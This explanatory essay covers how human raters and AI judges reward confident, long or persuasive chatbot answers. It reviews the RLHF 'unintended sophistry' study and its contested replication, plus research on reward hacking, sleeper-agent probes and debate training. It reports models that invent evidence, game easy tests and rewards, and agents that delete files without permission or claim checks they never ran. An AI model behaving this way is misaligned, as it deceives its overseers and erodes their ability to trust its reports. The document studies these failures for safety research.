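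Judges can also prefer a good-sounding version of an idea to one that someone has tried. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, compared untested rewrites of 26 ideas with the originals, which researchers had carried out. A judge who saw only the final text preferred the rewrite in ten cases, and access to related papers did not prevent this. Some of those rewrites could be improvements, but the judge had no results showing that they were.

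Where experiments are cheap, researchers can run them instead of asking for opinions. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a model's ideas into code, tests them and gives the model the results before it proposes more. On a task of training a small model to solve math problems, the system's best method reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 48.0% for the starting method and 68.8% for the best entry by students in a Stanford course. On a task of training a language model quickly, the system cut the training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but people had already cut it to 2.1 minutes.

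Even measured results can mislead if a model finds a way around the test. Early in development, several of the system's ideas let the model being trained see the text it was supposed to predict, so Si and colleagues had to change the evaluation to prevent this kind of reward hacking.

Experiments take time and computing power, so researchers have also tested whether models can forecast the results. In *TasteVal* (2026), models predicted a machine-learning experiment's score from its description, and newer models tended to make smaller errors. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models picked the better of two untested solutions to a machine-learning task more often than chance, but far from always. For research ideas, the best forecasts came from models trained on past outcomes, which fits what Wen and colleagues found.

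## What people reward when they rate chatbot answers

Developers use people's ratings of chatbot answers to rank models and to train new ones, so misjudging these answers can have wider effects than a panel misjudging a research proposal, which affects one project.

Raters usually see two answers to the same prompt side by side. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website that ranks language models, visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. Their votes count whether or not they checked any facts. An answer's position on the screen can also affect votes. In 2026 Arena began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, people in these comparisons tended to favor the answer on the left, although it should be no better on average. Models also had an advantage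 if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now corrects for both biases.

Paid raters can be in a hurry too. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid people 30 pence to score two answers for quality and 60 pence to check two for a list of errors. Median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than a minute and a half on the scores and less than three minutes on the error check. The researchers told raters to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but few could have done so thoroughly in that time.

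### Raters miss errors in assertive answers

Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone makes raters less likely to notice errors. They had five language models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. To vary the style, they gave the models hidden instructions to respond authoritatively and as if they knew the topic well, to be cautious and uncertain, to use technical language, or to use words suited to a child. Separate groups of raters scored the 1,500 answers for quality and checked them for errors. For each type of error, the researchers also checked 300 answers themselves. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused to do the task.

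| Instruction to the model | Answers in which raters marked a factual error | Answers in which researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Raters marked the most errors in the hesitant answers, which actually had the fewest. Even if every error they marked was real, their false positive rate for the assertive answers was about

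1 − 2.2/24.6 = 91%

The same calculation gives 79% for answers written without a style instruction and 43% for the hesitant ones. These are rough minimums, since raters may also have marked some correct answers as wrong.

Hosking and colleagues checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the differences in the error rates they found between styles could be due to chance. They also acknowledge that their checks were not strictly unbiased. But chance can't plausibly explain why they found so many more errors in the assertive answers than the raters did. Assertiveness was not a sign of accuracy here. They also noted that the hesitant answers tended to be shorter, which left less room for factual mistakes.

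Complex language had little effect on how many errors raters marked. The researchers found somewhat fewer errors in complex answers than in simple ones, so raters may have neglected a useful cue.

Answers that sounded more assertive also got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't prove that tone caused the higher scores, because a good answer may also come across as more assertive. The instruction to sound uncertain also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Earlier in the study, refusals lowered quality scores more than any other type of error. Factual errors lowered them much less, so a single quality score can hide a serious mistake.

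General impressions also influenced judgments of specific errors. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer to a different prompt. Raters correctly called these answers irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them. Being off-topic doesn't make a statement false. The reviewers who lowered a research idea's novelty score after disappointing results may have made a similar mistake.

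The five models are long out of date, so we can't apply their error rates to current chatbots. The finding about raters may last longer, because it concerns people. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluators relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser, and accepted well-written but wrong answers as credible. This fits the idea that people use such cues more when checking is harder, but the researchers also changed the rating forms along with the tasks, so we can't be sure the harder tasks were responsible.

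### Length, formatting and tone

Arena's votes come from a much larger group of people asking their own questions. To turn votes into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength, written β. The probability that model A beats model B is

P(A wins) = σ(β<sub>A</sub> − β<sub>B</sub>), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)

Two equally strong models each win half the time. A regression finds the strengths that best fit all the votes.

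Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to this regression in 2024. With length as the only style feature, the formula becomes

P(A wins) = σ(β<sub>A</sub> − β<sub>B</sub> + γz)

where z is the difference between the lengths of the two answers divided by their sum, and γ is the effect of length on votes. Dividing by the sum makes a difference of 20 words matter more between short answers than between long ones. It gives z = 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 words, but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500.

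Suppose, with invented numbers, that γ is 0.5, and that model A writes 600 words where model B writes 200. Then z is 400/800 = 0.5. If the models are equally strong, A wins with probability

σ(0.5 × 0.5) = σ(0.25) = 56%

A regression without the length term would attribute A's extra wins to greater strength. Once we include length, A and B come out equal.

Li and colleagues also adjusted for the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. Answer length had by far the largest effect. After this adjustment, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that had ranked surprisingly high, fell below most of the leading models of the time. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose and tied for first place on difficult prompts.

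*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025), an update, added emojis and emotional tone to the factors the ranking adjusts for. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time.

These adjustments have become standard practice. In April 2026 Arena published its past rankings for text, images, search and documents, with and without style control. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, runs a competing leaderboard. Its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes adjusting for length, formatting and loading time. But in August 2025 Arena stopped using style control by default for its search ranking, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat.

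People may have good reasons to vote this way. A numbered list is easier to follow while repairing a bicycle, and a longer answer may contain something the shorter one left out. Li and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting for length could unfairly lower the rank of a model that writes out its reasoning, because its answers may be both longer and more often correct. Users may also have asked for a particular tone. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them.

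Arena's style analyses have no separate measure of correctness, so they can't show that voters made a mistake. Hosking and colleagues did have one, which makes their result stronger evidence that people can be misled. In July 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard that takes account of factual accuracy as well as votes.

Style control counts headings and emojis, and the 2025 version distinguishes cheerful answers from gloomy ones, but neither version measures how confident an answer sounds. A confident answer with a wrong date would keep any advantage its tone gave it.

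### Corrections that readers overlook

Chatbots can also be right without making their point clear. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined how seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, respond when a user mentions a false statement while asking for something else. In one scenario, a student preparing for an exam repeats the statement and asks for search terms or study resources. Across five languages, the models pushed back in 65% of their responses to such requests, often indirectly, such as by calling a false claim an oversimplification. In 29% of all responses, they mixed pushback with praise or agreement.

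The researchers then tested whether people noticed. They recruited 300 speakers of English, German or Chinese and told them that the study was about the quality of a chatbot's suggestions. Each person read five responses to false statements, and rated how accurate each statement was before and after reading the response. Depending on the group, the responses

- said outright that the statement was wrong,
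- pushed back only indirectly,
- agreed first and then pushed back indirectly, or
- only agreed.

Among English and German speakers, only outright correction reliably lowered belief in the false statements. Even then, they rated the statements inaccurate less than half the time (47% in English and 44% in German), compared with 29% in both languages after indirect pushback.

Chinese speakers differed in that they showed a reliable change only when the response agreed first and then pushed back indirectly. If the researchers divided people evenly, each combination of language and response type had only about 25 participants, so this could be a fluke. The Chinese speakers also had more education on average. It would be risky to conclude that they prefer polite corrections.

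The models' responses to such requests averaged about 47 lines, of which only two or three contained pushback. The participants also had to pick out search terms they would use, so many probably looked for those and skimmed the rest, as a real student might well do.

The researchers knew that every statement in the test was false, so they could measure correctness independently of what people thought. The experiment also shows a benefit of expressed confidence, because a blunt correction serves the reader better than a tactful one when the chatbot is right.

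Arena's voters tend to favor long, cheerful answers, and both length and cheerfulness could make a correction easier to miss. However, the participants in this experiment did not say which kind of response they preferred, and the researchers did not test whether training on ratings had made the models indirect. They did find that making a model begin its response with "Wait a minute" was a partial remedy, since the model pushed back more often, though sometimes against true statements.

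### Why training should strengthen the cues

If raters reward length and confidence, training on their ratings should make both more common and less useful as signs of quality, as happened with polish in the opening example. Hosking and colleagues found preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got similar quality scores. But the models differed in many other ways, so RLHF may not have been the reason.

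The Llama 4 model that fell in Arena's 2025 adjustment is a more recent example. Arena called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model's drop in rank suggests that style had contributed to its success with voters, but doesn't show whether it was less accurate than the version Meta released to the public.

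In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyzed mathematically what RLHF teaches a model when raters see only part of what it did. They assume that raters form a belief about the rest and judge the model by the value they expect it to have produced. Standard RLHF assumes that raters see everything, so given enough data it favors the behavior with the highest average apparent value, J<sub>obs</sub>, which may not have the highest average true value, J.

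Raters may overestimate some results and underestimate others. If E<sup>+</sup> is the average overestimate and E<sup>−</sup> the average underestimate, then

J<sub>obs</sub> − J = E<sup>+</sup> − E<sup>−</sup>

Suppose the behavior that looks best differs from the one that is best. The best-looking behavior has a higher J<sub>obs</sub> and a lower J, so both sides of the equation are larger for it. Raters therefore overestimate it more than the best behavior, underestimate it less, or both.

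Lang and colleagues define two failures. In *deceptive inflation*, a model appears better while raters overestimate it more. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. In *overjustification*, raters underestimate the model less, but its behavior has less true value. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

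One of their examples can produce either failure. An assistant has installed the programming language Python and may then try to install NumPy, an add-on for numerical work. The user sees only a log. A successful installation normally adds nothing to the log, so the user can't tell whether the assistant installed NumPy or never tried. The assistant can also turn on detailed logging, which proves that the installation worked but annoys the user.

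Suppose the installation works half the time. Success is worth 5 points, failure costs 1 point and always shows up in the log, and a detailed log of a success costs 1 point. A trusting user who sees nothing about NumPy thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant installed it, and a suspicious user thinks there is a 10% chance. For a normal installation, the true value and the value to the trusting user are

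0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2

0.5 × (0.9 × 5) + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.75

The other values follow in the same way.

| What the assistant does | True value | Value to a trusting user | Value to a suspicious user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops without trying | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs normally | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Installs with a detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Installing NumPy normally is the best choice, but the assistant wouldn't learn to do that from either user's ratings. It would learn from the trusting user to do nothing and let the user assume that NumPy is there, which is deceptive inflation, and from the suspicious user to produce the detailed log, which is overjustification. Simply telling raters to be more skeptical could therefore replace one problem with the other.

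The same reasoning applies to a chatbot answer if we treat an unchecked fact as something the rater cannot see. An assertive tone could then lead the rater to overestimate the answer, and a long display of sources and reasoning could be a way to win over a suspicious rater. This goes somewhat beyond the theory, because Hosking's raters could have looked the facts up. Lang and colleagues also tested their results only in tiny simulated tasks with an artificial rater, so we can't tell from those tests how large either problem is in commercial chatbots.

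They did find that RLHF can work better if it takes into account what the rater believes about the unseen part. Standard RLHF failed in all four of their test cases. The adjusted method found the best behavior in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. To use it, developers would first have to find out what their raters believe. In some cases even that isn't enough, because very different preferences can produce exactly the same ratings.

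Using language models as judges avoids human impatience, but the models have their own biases. Arena reported in September 2026 that models prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. *Style Outweighs Substance* also found that the preferences of model judges did not correlate with more concrete measures of model behavior.

The theory may matter most for agents, which carry out long tasks while the user sees only a small part of the work. In October 2026 Arena compared 27 models over 90,000 agent sessions. Newer generations behaved better, but even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't. A trusting rater would reward a false report of a check, although these sessions don't show whether training on ratings caused the behavior.

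## The 2024 reading experiment and its failed replication

Hosking's raters overlooked errors in assertive answers, but nobody used those ratings to train a model. Wen and colleagues trained language models to score well on automatic stand-ins for human approval, then had people check answers from before and after the training. Half of the study was on programming and half on reading comprehension. In the reading half, people accepted many more wrong answers after the training, although the model was barely more accurate. Three other researchers have since argued that faults in the training setup explain much of this effect.

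### Correctness, approval and reward

Wen and colleagues distinguish three scores for a model's answer. *Correctness* is what developers want, but establishing it can take several experts with unlimited time. *Human approval* is the verdict of one person with only a few minutes. The *training reward* is an automatic substitute for that verdict, usually from a reward model, because asking a person about every answer in training would cost far too much.

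Training directly raises only the reward. Whether people's approval rises too depends on the reward model's mistakes. In 2017, researchers trained a model to write summaries using ROUGE as the reward, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a human-written one. The summaries scored well but were barely readable, so nobody would have approved them. But if the reward model makes the same mistakes as people, such as scoring rhetoric too highly, a model that exploits those mistakes will gain both reward and approval without getting more answers right.

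Wen and colleagues call this *unintended sophistry* (U-Sophistry), meaning that a model becomes better at convincing people of wrong answers without any developer intending it. This is harder to notice than an unreadable summary, because developers often look for problems by reading a few outputs, and those outputs may convince them too.

Earlier researchers had mostly studied models they had deliberately made misleading, for example by telling a model to deceive people or training it to write faulty code whenever a hidden trigger appeared. Wen and colleagues said the misleading behavior in their study arose from "standard, innocuous practices." Much of the later dispute is about whether the training was standard.

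### Three minutes per answer

The questions came from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of roughly 3,800 words, which most people would take about 15 minutes to read. Of each question's four possible answers, Wen and colleagues kept the right one and the wrong one that had attracted the most votes. The model had to choose between them and argue for its choice.

They started with Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and taught it the task with 531 examples. They then used RLHF to train it further in two separate ways:

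- The *task-specific* reward model had learned from 8,525 human evaluations of arguments about questions like these. The people who made those evaluations had no time limit.
- The *general* reward model had learned from 38,716 comparisons between chatbot answers on Arena, where length and formatting affect votes.

The researchers hired 45 people to judge the answers and gave each ten practice arguments. They dismissed those who did very badly, particularly anyone who seemed to agree with the model every time. The 35 who remained were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. For each answer, they saw the question, both options, the model's argument and the passage, and had three minutes to decide. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and nobody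 judged the same question twice.

Evaluators rated their confidence that the model was right as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and any rating above 50% counted as approval. Approval rose by 6.0 percentage points after training with the task-specific reward model and by 9.4 points with the general one, but correctness barely improved.

| | Task-specific, before | Task-specific, after | General, before | General, after |
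|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% | 58.5% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted (false positive rate) | 41.0% | 65.1% | 46.7% | 70.2% |

The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. Each question had two options, so the model must have chosen the same wrong one both times. Only its argument differed, which makes this a good way to isolate the effect of the arguments. With about 100 such questions for each reward model, the 24-point increase has a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way. The size of the effect is uncertain, but two increases this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

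The share of wrong verdicts also lets us estimate how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, which is close to the truth here, then

wrong verdicts = ½ × (right answers rejected) + ½ × (wrong answers accepted)

Rearranging this gives

right answers accepted − wrong answers accepted = 1 − 2 × wrong verdicts

where each term is a rate. For the task-specific reward model, the difference was 1 − 2 × 0.429 = 14 percentage points before training and 1 − 2 × 0.585 = −17 points after it. People had come to accept wrong answers more often than right ones, and would have done better by tossing a coin. For the general reward model, the difference shrank from 18 points to 4. The modest rise in approval therefore hid a much larger loss of accuracy among the judges.

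Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model and 76% with the general one, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the result. Nor can less time spent checking, since people used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. After the training, they were also more likely to accept a wrong answer with 100% confidence. But everyone had the same time limit, so the experiment doesn't show how much a longer one would have helped.

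Wen and colleagues also trained a version of the model that was rewarded only for correct answers. It gave more correct answers, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. Its arguments were generally unconvincing, so evaluators often said they weren't sure. This suggests that false positives increased because of what the training rewarded, not because of reinforcement learning in general.

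### How the arguments misled people

The model already invented evidence before RLHF, but some of it was nonsensical or unrelated to its answer. After RLHF, the invented evidence looked more relevant. For example, one passage discussed open access, which makes research papers free to read. Asked what effect redirecting funds would have, the model wrongly answered that publishers would get more money. It 
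supported this answer with general remarks about publishers' income before RLHF, and afterward with what looked like long quotations, including figures such as a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. An evaluator accepted the answer because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." Even if the figures had been genuine, a gain for the British economy would not mean more money for publishers.

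The arguments also became more consistent. In one case before RLHF, the model began by defending answer A and ended up defending answer B, which made the mistake easy to spot. After RLHF it usually kept defending the same answer. Its errors about cause and effect also became less obvious. Sometimes it quoted real lines from the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, so an evaluator who checked the quotation would still not have found the problem.

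Consistency and relevant evidence are normally good signs. A person who contradicts herself while defending an answer may well not understand the question, and before RLHF the model's contradictions were a useful warning to evaluators. RLHF seems to have removed many of these warnings without removing the mistakes behind them. Arena's style control would not have caught this, because it doesn't check whether a quotation is real.

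Wen and colleagues identified these tactics by reading arguments and evaluators' comments. They did not count how often each tactic occurred or test the tactics separately, so we can't tell how much of the increase in false positives came from invented evidence and how much from better-organized arguments.

### A probe that failed

Even if people can't spot a misleading answer, researchers may be able to detect it from the model's internal workings. A *probe* is a simple statistical test for a pattern in the numbers a language model computes while it reads or writes. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues built one from a pair of short texts in which an AI is asked whether it is helpful and answers yes in one and no in the other. They tried it on a "sleeper agent," a model that other researchers had trained to write faulty programs when a hidden trigger appeared.

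The probe picked out the faulty programs with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen bad output above a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 50%. Wen and colleagues built a more flexible version of the probe and tried many settings. It still worked on the sleeper agent, but it did little better than guessing on a model from their own study. They concluded that methods for detecting deliberately built deception may not work when misleading behavior arises unintentionally.

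The failure may have a simpler explanation. A sleeper agent has to register its trigger before it misbehaves, and a probe can detect that internal signal. A model that gives a wrong answer by mistake may have no comparable signal. The failure therefore counts against using lie detectors to catch wrong answers, but it is not evidence that the model was hiding the correct answer.

### The missing story

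In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that they first planned to build on the study. They used the published code to repeat the training with the general reward model and, like Wen and colleagues, saw the reward go up while accuracy went slightly down. But each of their trained models gave the same answer, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the published starting model, from before RLHF, chose B for 88.5% of questions. Wen's team had not known about this.

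Chandna and colleagues found a likely cause in the code, which cut the model's input text to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o compare each shortened story with the full one and assess whether it still contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o rated the shortened story insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the test questions. Some of these ratings may be wrong, but GPT-4o answered 95% and 92% of the two sets correctly from the full stories, so its ratings were probably reliable.

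The reward model scored each answer from the question, the two options and the model's argument, without the story. It would therefore score an accurate quotation and an equally plausible invented one about the same. Training for the task-specific reward model also used human evaluations without the story, so it could learn what kinds of argument people tended to accept but could not check an argument against the story.

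A model in this position usually couldn't find the right answer, and it lost little reward by inventing support for the wrong one. Chandna and colleagues argue that it therefore had little to learn except how to sound convincing. In Lang and colleagues' terms, the reward model was a rater with only a partial view of the situation, and it lacked the information needed to judge correctness.

Chandna and colleagues complain that Wen and colleagues' paper never mentions these restrictions. That is slightly unfair about the reward model, because an appendix to the paper lists the inputs for each stage of training and doesn't include the passage among the reward model's. But the appendix also omits the passage from the other stages of the reading task, so most readers would probably have taken the omission for shorthand. It does not say that the trained model received shortened stories.

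### Training with the full text

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with three changes:

- They gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training.
- They replaced Llama 2 7B with Llama 3.1 8B, because Llama 2 can take in only 4,096 tokens at a time, fewer than an average passage contains.
- They changed the instructions, so that the model explained its reasoning before it gave an answer. The new instructions also described a system that marks each quotation as verified or unverified, and told the reward model not to trust unverified ones.

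Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose too. A training curve in the same work shows an increase from 36% to 70%. The 36% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, perhaps because some early responses ended before the model gave an answer.

Chandna and colleagues had changed several things at once, so they also ran an *ablation*, an experiment that undoes one change to see how much it mattered. They kept the new model and instructions but again withheld the story from the reward model and shortened it for the model in training.

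| Model and instructions | Story | Accuracy after training | Did reward rise while accuracy fell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Shortened or missing | About 50% | Yes |
| New | Shortened or missing | Not much above guessing | No |
| New | Full | 72% | No |
| Original | Full | Not tested | Not tested |

The last two tests with the new model differ only in whether they include the full story, so the full text helped the model learn to answer correctly. But the reward hacking had already disappeared while the text was still missing, so the new model or the new instructions must have stopped it. Chandna and colleagues say at one point that the missing text entirely explains the original reward hacking, but their ablation contradicts this.

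The instructions about quotations may have made a difference, because a reward model that gives less credit for unverified quotations is less likely to reward invented evidence, even if it has no access to the story. Chandna and colleagues did not test the new model and the new instructions separately. Each run took about three days on eight expensive graphics processors, and their budget was limited. They argue that the original result is fragile whichever change made it disappear, since the model was only slightly newer and the instructions only somewhat more realistic.

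They also defined reward hacking narrowly, as accuracy falling while the reward rises. Wen and colleagues' hypothesis requires only that approval rise more than correctness. If the reward rose in the ablation while accuracy stayed near 50%, the model might still have been learning to persuade people, which the test for reward hacking would not have detected.

It is also unclear whether the shortened stories mattered more for the model in training or for the reward model, because Chandna and colleagues never gave the full story to only one of them. The version that Wen and colleagues rewarded only for correct answers became more accurate. Roughly one question in eight could still be answered from the remaining text, and the wording of the options may have given away others. If the version rewarded for correct answers received the same shortened stories, a model could learn something useful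 from them when the reward was reliable, and the reward model's lack of information may have been the more serious fault.

Nor did anyone ask people to judge the new model's answers. A model can become more accurate while its remaining mistakes become more convincing. Suppose that the false positive rate had still risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original experiment, while accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Out of 100 answers, people would have accepted

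51 × 0.467 ≈ 24 wrong answers before training

28 × 0.702 ≈ 20 wrong answers after training

People would then accept slightly fewer wrong answers overall, but would be worse at recognizing the wrong answers they saw. This would benefit someone who asks many routine questions, but might not benefit someone responsible for catching the rare serious mistake.

### Was the training realistic?

Wen's team replied in a statement published with the version of the re-analysis on the online forum LessWrong in December 2025. They said the reward models' flaws were part of the design. In practice, people have too little time to check every answer against a long article, so the researchers withheld the passage to imitate that kind of supervision. They also pointed out that earlier studies of debate had withheld the QuALITY passages from judges.

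The comparison with debate supports only part of the setup. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes a debate of this kind as one in which two models read the whole text and argue for opposite answers, and only the judge can't see the text. In Wen's experiment, the model that had to answer was also missing most of the text. The judges in the earlier studies had other help too, such as an opposing argument or marks showing which quotations were genuine.

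In their three minutes, Wen's evaluators could look up a quotation or search the passage for a relevant paragraph. The reward model didn't have the passage, so it was a poor imitation of them and probably easier to fool.

Wen's team also said that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that companies without the computing power of the largest AI developers might face the same problem. They may well be right, but that doesn't make shortening this severe typical. A company that found its model was missing essential information for seven out of eight questions would presumably try to fix that. Chandna and colleagues say a commercial developer would consider both faults major bugs.

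Wen's team had a better case that the misleading behavior was unintended in the ordinary sense. They had not told the model to deceive anyone, shown it examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception, and a reward function doesn't become a deliberate attempt to cause deception just because a model can exploit it. But they had also claimed in the original paper that the training was standard, and training can have unintended effects without being standard.

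### Misled readers and ordinary training

The dispute involves two separate claims. The first is that this model's arguments misled the people who judged them. The second is that ordinary RLHF produces models like this one.

The re-analysis leaves the claim about people largely intact. Whatever was wrong with the training, the evaluators accepted more wrong answers when they read the resulting arguments than they had before, even with the passage on their screens. The comparison held the question and the wrong option constant, so it is fairly good evidence that better arguments can mislead people even when they can check. Its main weaknesses are that it used few evaluators and one small model, and that no other team has repeated it.

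The claim about ordinary RLHF is much weaker as a result, because it depended on the training being similar to what developers normally do, and the training in the reading task was not. Chandna and colleagues also showed that a more realistic setup can make a model more accurate, but they tested only the general reward model, and only on the reading task. They expect the task-specific reward model to have the same problem, which is plausible because it also learned without the story.

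They agree that training on human feedback can encourage models to mislead people, and say this has already happened in commercial systems that learned from users' reactions rather than paid raters' judgments. But they argue that this experiment provides little evidence about how often or how strongly it happens in standard RLHF, and that its estimates are probably too high.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a similar distinction for research on deception and other humanlike failures in AI. They argue that a claim about what a model does needs different evidence from a claim about why it does it, and that researchers often test a single setup without checking how much their choices affect the results. In one of their examples, the measured rate of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9% depending on how they scored the same outputs. Fluri worked on both this paper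 and the re-analysis, so the paper isn't an independent judgment of the dispute. Its point about checking choices also applies to the re-analysis, which tested few combinations of its own changes.

### Evidence from other experiments

Nobody appears to have repeated the reading experiment with human evaluators since the re-analysis. Other studies have tested parts of the argument, mostly with AI judges.

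The closest study is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether a model learns to fool a weaker AI judge that is given the whole problem. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to judge from the model's written solution whether its answer was correct. The researchers knew the right answers but did not use them in this training.

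At first the model's accuracy rose from slightly below the judge's own 67% to a peak of about 73%. Then it fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became less correlated with whether the answers were right. Missing text can't explain this, so reward hacking can happen without the faults in Wen's setup. But an AI judge may have weaknesses that people don't share, and the experiment did not test whether the wrong solutions would have convinced a person.

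Chandna and colleagues saw accuracy and reward rise together over 536 training steps, but accuracy might have started to fall if they had continued training. Kenton's experiment shows that reward hacking can follow early improvement. The two studies differ too much in their models and tasks to predict when any such fall would begin.

Kenton and colleagues also tried adding a critic rewarded for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. This kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy to about 75%, compared with 77% for a model trained directly on the right answers. But in early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every case, because the judge favored long arguments. The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words, which sometimes left it too little room to explain a real mistake.

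*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained two Qwen3 models to change a simulated listener's beliefs, with no reward for accuracy. With a stubborn listener, the average change in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. In one set of test games with stubborn listeners, invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The models used false information more often after training with a stubborn listener than with a neutral one, so a listener who is merely hard to convince may encourage more invention.

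Like Wen's model, these models were rewarded for convincing someone and had little incentive to be right. The experiment therefore supports Chandna's explanation of why Wen's model invented evidence. It doesn't show how close ordinary RLHF comes to rewarding persuasion alone.

Two other studies looked at feedback on ordinary assistant tasks. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%. In a marketplace scenario, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims, vague "weasel words" and paltering (using true statements to mislead). These measures concern the model's language, so they don't show whether anyone believed something false as a result.

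*RLHS* (2025) did include an experiment with people, in which 200 participants used chatbots based on Llama 3 8B in simulated shopping scenarios and later decided whether to keep or return what they had bought. One chatbot had learned from immediate feedback, and the other from hindsight feedback, which took some later consequences into account. People were marginally more satisfied at first with the chatbot trained on immediate feedback. In tests outside the shopping scenarios, models trained on hindsight feedback did better on every measure used. Delaying feedback until people know more about the outcome may therefore work better than asking them to judge more carefully at the start, at least when the outcome arrives soon enough to use in training.

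## Wrong programs that passed their reviewers' tests

In the programming half of Wen and colleagues' study, the reviewers had an advantage over people reading an argument because they could run the programs. They still accepted more wrong programs after the model was trained. The training had rewarded the model for writing programs that passed simple tests, the kind the reviewers wrote.

### Two easy tests as the reward

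The problems came from APPS, a collection of programming puzzles with tests for checking solutions. Wen and colleagues first trained DeepSeek-Coder 7B, a small coding model, to imitate the reference solutions. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how reviewers had tested programs in a pilot study. Those reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The researchers therefore rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, meaning the two that the original model's programs passed most often.

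In a later check, this rule correlated 0.59 with the reviewers' verdicts, nearly as high as the correlation between different reviewers' verdicts (0.63). The verdicts correlated only 0.49 with whether a program was correct. In lens model terms, the verdicts followed the two easy tests more closely than they followed the quality the reviewers were trying to judge.

Wen and colleagues hired 20 students and kept the ten who did well enough on practice programs. They dismissed students who submitted verdicts that seemed to come from ChatGPT or who rejected programs after testing them with input in the wrong format.

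| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs that reviewers accepted (false positive rate) | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

Reviewers approved 14.3 percentage points more programs after the training, although the share of correct programs barely changed. If we treat that share as constant, we can work out which programs gained the extra approval. Every additional wrong program that reviewers accept raises both approval and errors, while every additional right program raises approval and lowers errors. So

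extra wrong programs accepted + extra right programs accepted = 14.3

extra wrong programs accepted − extra right programs accepted = 45.7 − 31.3 = 14.4

Adding the two lines and halving the result shows that reviewers accepted about 14.35 more wrong programs per 100 reviewed, and essentially no more correct ones. Almost all of the apparent improvement came from mistakes that reviewers missed.

Reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety, so they didn't put in less effort. As in the reading task, the false positive rates come from only about 100 problems, so the 18-point increase has a margin of error of roughly 13 points. Nine of the ten reviewers made more errors after the model was trained, and the average increase was barely significant (p = 0.049).

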